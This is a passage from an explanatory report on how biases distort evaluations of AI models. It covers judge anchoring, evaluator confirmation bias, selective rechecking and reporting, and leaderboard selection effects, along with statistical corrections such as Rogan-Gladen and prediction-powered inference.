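In a test of GPT-4.1 on a single summary, two common remedies did not reduce the total effect of an earlier mark on the model's marking. The earlier mark lowered the result by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier marks, and by 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step through the criteria.

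The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. For 219 messages, the researchers showed it a wrong label as the earlier verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% with the ordinary prompt, but was 74.4% with the warning. In another 222 cases, an earlier program had mislabelled the message. GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of these mistakes when it saw the program's label, and 22% when it did not. Since the warning did not help in both settings, the safest course is to leave the old verdict out of the prompt.

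### Numeric cues and repeated estimates

A number in the prompt can also inflate a score. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. Some prompts included a stated number of errors, which was not always correct. When this number rose by four, from two below the true count to two above it, four GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors. The other two models, both Gemini, barely changed their counts, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so this is not clear evidence that they were more careful.

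In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and invented five others. This could be anchoring, or the model may have been following an instruction to find six.

Either explanation is a problem for an evaluator who scores models by how closely their error count matches the true one. On 83 of the passages, telling the models the correct number raised this score by an average of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models learned hardly anything about where the errors were, and a score based on the corrections themselves rose by only 0.04.

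Averaging several estimates reduces random error, so an evaluator might ask a judge for five estimates instead of one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on classic biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. One example described a keen birdwatcher and asked a model for the probability that he drove a lorry and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

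The method did not reliably remove bias. Of 45 tests that Jhang specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the expected direction. Only one effect reached the minimum size that Jhang had said would matter, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. Using the weights to average a given set of estimates made almost no difference, so the added error came from asking for weights.

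The likely reason is that the model writes all five estimates in one response, each with the earlier ones in view, so they tend to share errors. A panel of several model judges can share errors too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's self-description in a way that people's ratings did not. Adding more judges to the panel would have made that bias look more like a consensus.

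### Models correcting people, and people validating models

Evaluators usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. But people's votes contain mistakes, and evaluators have begun to use models to find them. Neither check can detect a preference that people and models share.

Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and developers use it both to train models and to test whether models prefer the same answers as people. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues audited its 8,552 test pairs. For each pair, they measured the probability Qwen3.5-9B assigned to the human choice, first with the pair alone and then after giving the model a similar pair with its label. They flagged the 450 pairs whose results stood out most. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair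 that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was wrong.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same cases, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The number of errors depends heavily on how many models must agree. Gemini also judged 18% of a random sample of labels to be wrong, compared with 32% of the flagged ones. Either nearly a fifth of the human choices in the test are wrong, or Gemini and the annotators often judged answers by different criteria.

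Song and colleagues also checked the human choices against those of three other models. The models disagreed with the human choice on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors and 87% to 95% of the unanimous ones. The researchers conclude that the benchmark penalises models for choosing the better answer.

That is probably true of some pairs, but the check is less independent than it looks. One of the three models was a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, and the pairs had been selected partly because Qwen3.5-9B rated the human choice implausible. Another was Gemma, which, like Gemini, comes from Google. No new people looked at the pairs, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share leanings.

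Suppose a dataset correctly records people's preferences for 1,000 pairs of answers, and a model matches 700 of them. A second model, which shares the first one's bias towards long answers, reviews the labels and wrongly reverses 60 where people chose the shorter answer and both models favour the longer one. The first model's score rises from 70% to 76%, although neither the model nor people's preferences have changed.

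Some of the evidence avoids this circularity. Song and colleagues also repaired labels in the training data, trained a model on them, and tested it on the original human choices. Its accuracy was 69.0%, against 68.5% for a model trained on the unrepaired data. If the repairs had only replaced people's preferences with Gemini's, agreement with people should have fallen. But the gain is small and comes from a single training run on each version of the data.

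Validating a model judge against people can miss biases that they share. If voters and the judge both favour bold text, the judge will match the votes well, and the evaluator will take this as proof that it can assess quality. High overall agreement can also hide faults that people don't have. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four model judges favoured long answers and the fourth did not, and warns that agreement with people can obscure such differences. Results also depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices could shift labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

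Tests with answers fixed in advance are a better way to check a judge. A padded answer is no better than the original, and a text deserves the same mark whatever number appears beside it. Planted flaws serve the same purpose, as long as people confirm that they really are flaws. Such tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, but they don't depend on the judge and the voters having different tastes. (If an evaluator knows how often a judge is wrong, it is also possible to adjust the judge's pass rate.)

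Checking preference labels requires asking more people. To find out how many of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, several new annotators could judge the 450 flagged pairs mixed with a random sample of the others. They would need to judge without seeing the old labels or the models' choices, since people who expect an answer to be right tend to confirm it. If most of them agreed with the models on a flagged pair, the old label would be an error. If they split evenly, neither answer would be clearly better, and the pair should be dropped from the benchmark instead of having its label reversed.

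## Evaluators who expect a particular result

People who test a model usually already have an opinion of it. They may have built it or paid for it, or they may know it is usually right. Confirmation bias can then affect which outputs they check, how hard they look for mistakes and which results they report.

### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in two experiments how well people check a model they have reason to trust. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then gave a new estimate. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In earlier tests, it had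 answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Their opinions moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so 50% is 0 and 75% is 1.10.

Half of the participants first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did (1.07 against 1.60). They also did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was not detectably better.

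### Bias or sensible trust

Moving towards the model's answer is not in itself a mistake. Someone who has no idea of the answer, but knows that a source is right three times out of four, should give that source's answer a 75% chance every time, even when it is wrong. That is a move of 1.10. The average move in the experiment was 1.33, and people who had read both arguments moved about as far as the model's record alone would justify. Participants didn't know the exact record, so little of the movement looks clearly excessive.

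The participants' accuracy suggests that they trusted the model too little, or on the wrong occasions. They scored 71% overall, but would have scored 75% by adopting all its answers. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. They must therefore have missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. Not all of the 72 had detected an error, because in 20 of these cases GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

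An evaluator who always defers to the model will give every model a score of 100%, which makes the evaluation useless, even though deferring is a good strategy for someone who only wants the right answer.

The second experiment is better evidence of bias, because it recorded people's confidence before and after they did their own research. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

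On average, the research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer. But they also became more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. This happened in both groups, and even when participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, no better than GPT-4's.

Trust in GPT-4 doesn't easily explain the increase, because participants could already take its answer into account before they started their research. People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a false answer as they learn more, unless the evidence is misleading. GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, and some may have concerned points on which online sources mislead both people and models.

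In the published version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), participants commonly explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding no error is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%, confident that the answer is right. If research exposed 90% of wrong answers, the figure would be 97%. The searches in this experiment were probably closer to the first case. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert find the truth.

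The bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to check, as Recchia and colleagues point out.

### What programmers expected, felt and measured

People can also misjudge how much a model helps them with work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The programmers recorded their time on each task and, at the end of the study, estimated how much AI had helped.

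| | Change in time per task when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers' final estimate implies 48 minutes. That estimate was close to what they had expected before the trial. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to guess how long each task would otherwise have taken, and their original expectation could easily have influenced that guess. The trial did not test this explanation. AI may also have made the work feel quicker by making it less tiring.

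The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among ten programmers from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

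METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers' expectations affected who took part. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which programmers had forecast a large time saving. The programmers' forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative.

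Other evidence suggests a much larger effect by mid-2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

Even with these later results, the first group of programmers' impressions still differed from their time records by 39 percentage points. A company that asks its staff whether a tool saves them time may learn mostly what they expected of it.

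### Checking only the failures

Researchers can bias a score by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, even if they judge every answer they check correctly. Suppose a grading program marks 60 of a model's 100 answers right and 40 wrong. The researchers expected a better score, so they recheck the 40, find that 20 were right, and report 80%. But the program also wrongly marked 6 of the 60 right, and the researchers didn't recheck those, so the true score is 74%.

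| What the researchers recheck | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Only answers marked wrong | 80% |
| Only answers marked right | 54% |
| Everything | 74% |

The corrections that raised the score from 60% to 80% were all justified, and the new score is closer to the truth. It is still too high, and the careful checking makes it look more trustworthy than it is. Comparisons with other models are distorted even more. Another model with the same true score and the same grading errors will appear to be 20 points behind if nobody rechecks its failures. The third row of the table shows that a sceptic who rechecks only the passes makes an even larger error in the other direction.

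The physics audit described earlier used this approach on four of its six benchmarks, so it could have missed undeserved marks. The audit of rule-following benchmarks showed that such marks can matter a good deal.

Bugs in the evaluation code can cause the same problem. Suppose each evaluation starts with one bug, which is equally likely to raise the score by five points or lower it by five. Researchers who look for bugs only when a score disappoints them will fix the ones that lower scores and keep the ones that raise them. Their published scores will be 2.5 points too high on average.

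To avoid this, researchers can recheck passes and failures at the same rate, or pick the answers to recheck at random. They also need to decide how much to recheck before they see the score. Otherwise, they may stop as soon as they get a score they like.

### Reporting the best of several results

Selective reporting inflates scores even if the grading is perfect. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on its own 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 72.2%. If the company publishes only that score, readers will see an improvement of 2.2 points that doesn't exist. With 27 variants, the false improvement would be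 about 2.9 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, the voting site run by LMArena, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much a company could gain from chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

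Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. At that margin, the better of two identical copies would be overrated by about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by more than 20. Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the best one's lead. Two versions of a larger model, for example, were rated 1097 and 1059. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the results, since they had entered their own models on the site.

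LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as a released model collects fresh votes. If a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promises to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. The company also says that all developers may test several variants.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from chance, but the speed depends on what the site does with the old votes. If it pools 2,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, about half of this inflation remains. Reducing it to a tenth would take 18,000 new votes. If the site discards the old votes, the inflation disappears at once.

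Fresh votes can't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that voters on that site like best, because that variant really does win more votes, though it may be no better at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had customised its listed Llama 4 entry for human preference and should have made this clearer. Willison also objects that private testing encourages companies to game the ranking, and that withdrawing the other variants' scores hides useful information about how well a company is doing.

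The inflation is smaller when a company tests all its variants on the same questions, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the scores of ten equally good variants have a correlation of *r*, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.9, the 2.2 points in the example become 0.7. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. Outsiders can't measure that correlation, because they never see the variants the company discarded.

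Hidden variants hardly matter when comparing most neighbouring models on a leaderboard, because the gap between the models is already too small to show which is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was not statistically significant, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants.

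Leaderboards overrate their winners even when every developer reports honestly, because the top score is the highest of many noisy numbers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect from the models' results on each task. They draw a random sample of *m* of the *N* tasks, rank the models on the sample, and record how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on all *N* tasks. They repeat this thousands of times and multiply the average excess by √(*m*/*N*), because scores on a smaller sample are noisier.

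On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, this method lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group that they can't rank from the test results. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

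### Tuning one method harder than another

Most machine-learning methods have settings that researchers adjust until the method works well. Researchers have an obvious reason to spend the most time adjusting the method they invented, and they may spend much less on the baseline, the older method they compare it with.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and 2 of the baseline, and identifies the best of each. On average, the best of 20 is 3.7 points better than a typical setting and the best of 2 is 1.1 points better, so the new method comes out 2.6 points ahead. Unlike the gain from selective reporting, this lead will persist on new questions, because the tuned system really is more accurate. But the lead came from the extra tuning, so the researcher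 would be wrong to credit it to the method.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on a related kind of unequal effort, in which researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget but varied the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

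Developers do not have equal access to this data. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain from the data, but not how much any company actually gained or how often researchers neglect their baselines.

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the researchers report how many settings they tried for each method. Asking a model to review the experiment is not a dependable substitute, since model judges often excused deliberately planted flaws such as extra tuning for one method. The simplest precaution is to give both methods the same number of trials. This is still not perfectly fair if one method needs more tuning, so a careful researcher would also show how each method improves as the number of trials grows.

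### Blinding

Blinding means hiding information that might bias an evaluator, such as which model wrote an answer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that arenas, where people vote on models' answers, already hide the models' names. This doesn't stop voters from favouring answers written in a style they like.

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, ten extra participants checked questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 other participants, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have held back the best participants and helped the worst. This is only weak evidence, because the group was very small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

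A blinded checker can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model answers 75% of two-option questions correctly. A checker who defers to it completely will give it a score of 100%, as they would any other model. A checker who works independently, and is right 73% of the time whether or not the model is, will agree with it on 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27, or 62%, of the questions. Both scores are wrong, but the independent checker will at least give better models higher scores.

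These results support blinding evaluators who have strong prior opinions, but they do not show how much blinding changes scores in practice. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to grade the same outputs with or without knowing which ones came from their own model.

### Plans fixed in advance

Researchers can also pre-register a study by publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

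The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how an analysis plan can help. The plan called for a test on all 106 participants, which found no significant difference between those who received GPT-4's research questions and those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%), and the difference was statistically significant. Researchers without a plan might have reported from this early result that AI guidance makes people worse at checking AI. Recchia and colleagues reported both results and labelled the early one as exploratory. They also listed their departures from the plan, including a change to the bonuses partway through.

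Fixing the tasks in advance may have mattered in METR's first trial too, where programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier studies that counted lines of code, code submissions or similar outputs found that AI raised them by 14% to 51%. Such counts can rise without anyone getting more done, for instance if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. The studies also involved different people and tools, so the difference in method may not explain the different results.

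A fixed plan didn't protect METR's second experiment, because programmers withheld tasks before random assignment. A plan also can't make anyone tune a baseline well. None of these examples measures the average effect of pre-registration on machine-learning results. Measuring that would require comparing similar evaluations with and without a registered plan, ideally with the plans assigned at random.

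### Independent replication

Repeating a test on new questions has the clearest measured effect. Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the top model's score was off by 2.4 points when judged against the other half. This error is larger than on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks, but it shows how much luck can contribute to a winning score. Their statistical correction reduced the error to 0.7 points.

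A new team can also find a different explanation for a result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. This suggests that many of them answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy will stop helping once the model knows everything the person knows. In the team's new experiment, where participants knew little about the topics, people working with the model did worse than the model alone.

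A replication helps only if it changes whatever caused the error. If the second team reuses the questions and answer key, a model that scored well because the questions happened to suit it will score well again, and a poorly tuned baseline will still lose if the team copies the original settings. The best people to test whether a new method beats an old one would be equally happy to see either win, and would use new questions and tune both methods themselves.

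## Correcting a score for known errors in the labels

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong, and in which direction, can often calculate what the score would have been without those errors. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge repeats the errors. The same calculation works for any faulty label, whether from a model judge, a hurried annotator or a medical record.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

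Suppose a model judge marks another model's answers right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The answers it passes are a mixture of right ones and wrong ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

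Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model is right 70% of the time, the judge will pass 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 69%, of its answers. The correction gives the true rate of (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 70%.

The raw score is close to the truth here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The same judge would give 41% to a model that is right 30% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates models below a certain true score and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the gap between models, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.7 here,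 so a true gap of 60 points becomes 42.

The correction also works for the earlier example of missed diagnoses. The records missed 40% of ill people but never listed a healthy person as ill, so their sensitivity was 0.6 and their specificity 1. Dividing the measured precision of 40% by 0.6 gives the true figure, 66.7%.

In practice the error rates are themselves estimates, and small errors in them can change the corrected score a great deal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs from different reviewers, which GPT-5.4 had classed as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms out of 94 are compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 9%, so if GPT-5.4 had called 5% of a large set similar, the set might have contained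 no similar pairs.

### Error rates that differ between models

Suppose a second model is also right 70% of the time, but it writes so confidently that the judge fails only 70% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. The judge will pass 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%, of its answers. An evaluator who corrects this score with the first model's error rates gets (0.72 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 74.3%. The correction has widened the gap between two equally accurate models from 3 points to 4.3. With the second model's own specificity, the formula gives the correct score of 70%.

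Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result, but a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the answer key shows how often each model is right. The judge, Mistral Large, was given a model's reasoning without its final answer and graded whether it led to the right option. On biology questions, the judge passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

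| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | about −33 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

The correction with shared error rates put the better model far behind, with a 95% confidence interval of −49 to −19 points. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. For Gemma, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, so the formula divided by about 0.09.

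Correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can give a wrong result even when a test finds no significant difference between the models' error rates. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, and the judge's overall quality (sensitivity + specificity − 1) did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

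The same problem arises when comparing groups. In the earlier example, 20% of the people in each of two groups were ill, but the records missed 20% of the ill people in group A and 60% in group B, so the recorded rates were 16% and 8%. Dividing both rates by the average sensitivity, 0.6, gives 27% and 13%, so illness still looks twice as common in group A. Dividing each rate by its own group's sensitivity, 0.8 or 0.4, gives 20% for both. The evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for every model or group in the comparison.

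### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It has three steps:

1. The judge marks all the answers. Say it passes 72% of 10,000.
2. People mark a random sample of the same answers. Say they pass 132 of 200, or 66%, while the judge had passed 138 of those 200, or 69%. On average, the human mark is 3 points lower than the judge's.
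3. The evaluator adds this average difference to the judge's overall score: 72% − 3 = 69%.

The method works because the average human mark equals the judge's average mark plus the average difference between the two (human minus judge). The judge's average is known for all 10,000 answers, and human labels on a random sample give an unbiased estimate of the average difference. A poor judge makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge passed everything, its score would be 100%, the average difference would be −34 points, and the estimate would be 66%, the same as from the human labels alone.

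But the sample must be random. The grading program in the previous section passed 60 of 100 answers when 74 were right, so the human marks average 14 points higher than the program's across all the answers. Researchers who sampled only the 40 failures, half of which were right, would find an average difference of 50 points and calculate a corrected score of 110%. Researchers also can't use the sample to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer mistakes on the sample than on the other answers.

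Most versions of the method also require that earlier results do not affect which items people label next. Some arenas break this rule by using the votes so far to decide which models to compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to such cases.

The one advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is that it still works if the human labels come from an easier or harder test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the labels come from an old test on which the first model was right half the time. The judge would have passed 55% of those answers, 5 points too many. If the new score is 69% and the truth is 70%, subtracting 5 points gives 64%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 70%. But Fiedler's results show that error rates can't be assumed to carry over, so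 labelling a sample of the answers under test is safer.

### How much a judge adds

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get. It takes the average human score on the sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average score on all the answers and its average on the sample. In the example above, this is 66% + λ × (72% − 69%). Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge's scores out. The evaluator estimates the λ that makes the result most precise, which is lower for a worse judge.

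For the first model, with 10,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the standard formulas give these results:

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 69% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 70% | ±6.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.6 points |

The raw score has by far the smallest margin, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. For the second model, the raw score would be 72% ± 0.9, a range that excludes the true score. The Rogan-Gladen correction is slightly less precise than the human labels alone because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the model's score directly. Lee and colleagues compared seven model judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the correction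 to beat human labels alone, however many answers the judge scored. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbots, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge.

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between the judge's marks and people's. If people label *m* of *N* answers, the result is about as precise as

*m* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

human labels would be on their own. For the first model ρ² is 0.48, so 200 labels are worth about 380. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the judge made human labels worth about 1.5 times as much when ρ² was 0.4 and 2.3 times as much when it was 0.6. At 0.2 the gain could be almost nothing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition.

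Gains on real votes can be smaller. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two model judges and human votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons. In some cases, the 90% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan-Gladen correction. But the usual formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. These judges agreed poorly with people and seem to have added no precision.

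When the judge contributes little, the result depends on which questions happen to be in the human-labelled sample. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval of 9 to 20 points excluded the true value. Gemma probably did unusually well, by chance, on the one-third of questions set aside as the labelled sample.

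Scores from a judge that agrees closely with people still need correcting. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false differences when agreement coefficients were between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is likely because such a judge makes few random errors, so any consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect.

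Arawjo illustrates this with artificial data on two versions of a program that gives feedback after practice job interviews. The new version writes more plainly and is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but its answers are shorter and the judge rewards length. The judge's agreement coefficient was 0.83, and its raw scores put the new version 0.08 points behind. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The person labelling the answers didn't need to know that the judge rewarded length.

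### The wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard

A correction's reliability depends on where its error rates come from, as Guo found when estimating how many labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, the benchmark built with a failure screen. Existing relabellings cover only the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet. For the other 5,090 images, many of them sketches, Guo used two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it, which they did for 35.6% of the images.

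To correct this figure, Guo needed to know how often the judges caught wrong labels and how often they rejected correct ones. Those rates varied widely between sets of images. The table shows them, calculated from Guo's figures for precision and recall, with the corrected share of wrong labels that each set implies:

| Images used to measure the judges' errors | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected | Corrected share |
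|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all missed | 66% | 14% | 42% |
| ImageNet images that pass ImageNet-Hard's screen | 72% | 8% | 43% |
| A sample of the other half, which a volunteer labelled | 65% | 9% | 48% |
| Random ImageNet images | 47% | 3% | 74% |
| ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard | 40% | 6% | 87% |

Guo also tested the corrections on 323 images from the ImageNet half, where the relabelling had found 32% of labels wrong. The error rates in the first two rows gave estimates of 6% and 14%, so 42% is probably too low for the other half as well. The rates from random images gave the right answer, but that doesn't show that they hold for sketches.

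The estimate of 48% is the most credible, because its error rates come from the same kinds of image as the ones being corrected. It still depends on one volunteer, who could decide on only 143 of 200 images and judged 41% of those labels wrong. The same approach failed for ImageNet-A, where the judges caught only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer thought wrong. The correction raised a 4% rejection rate to an estimate of 43%, far above the volunteer's 10%.

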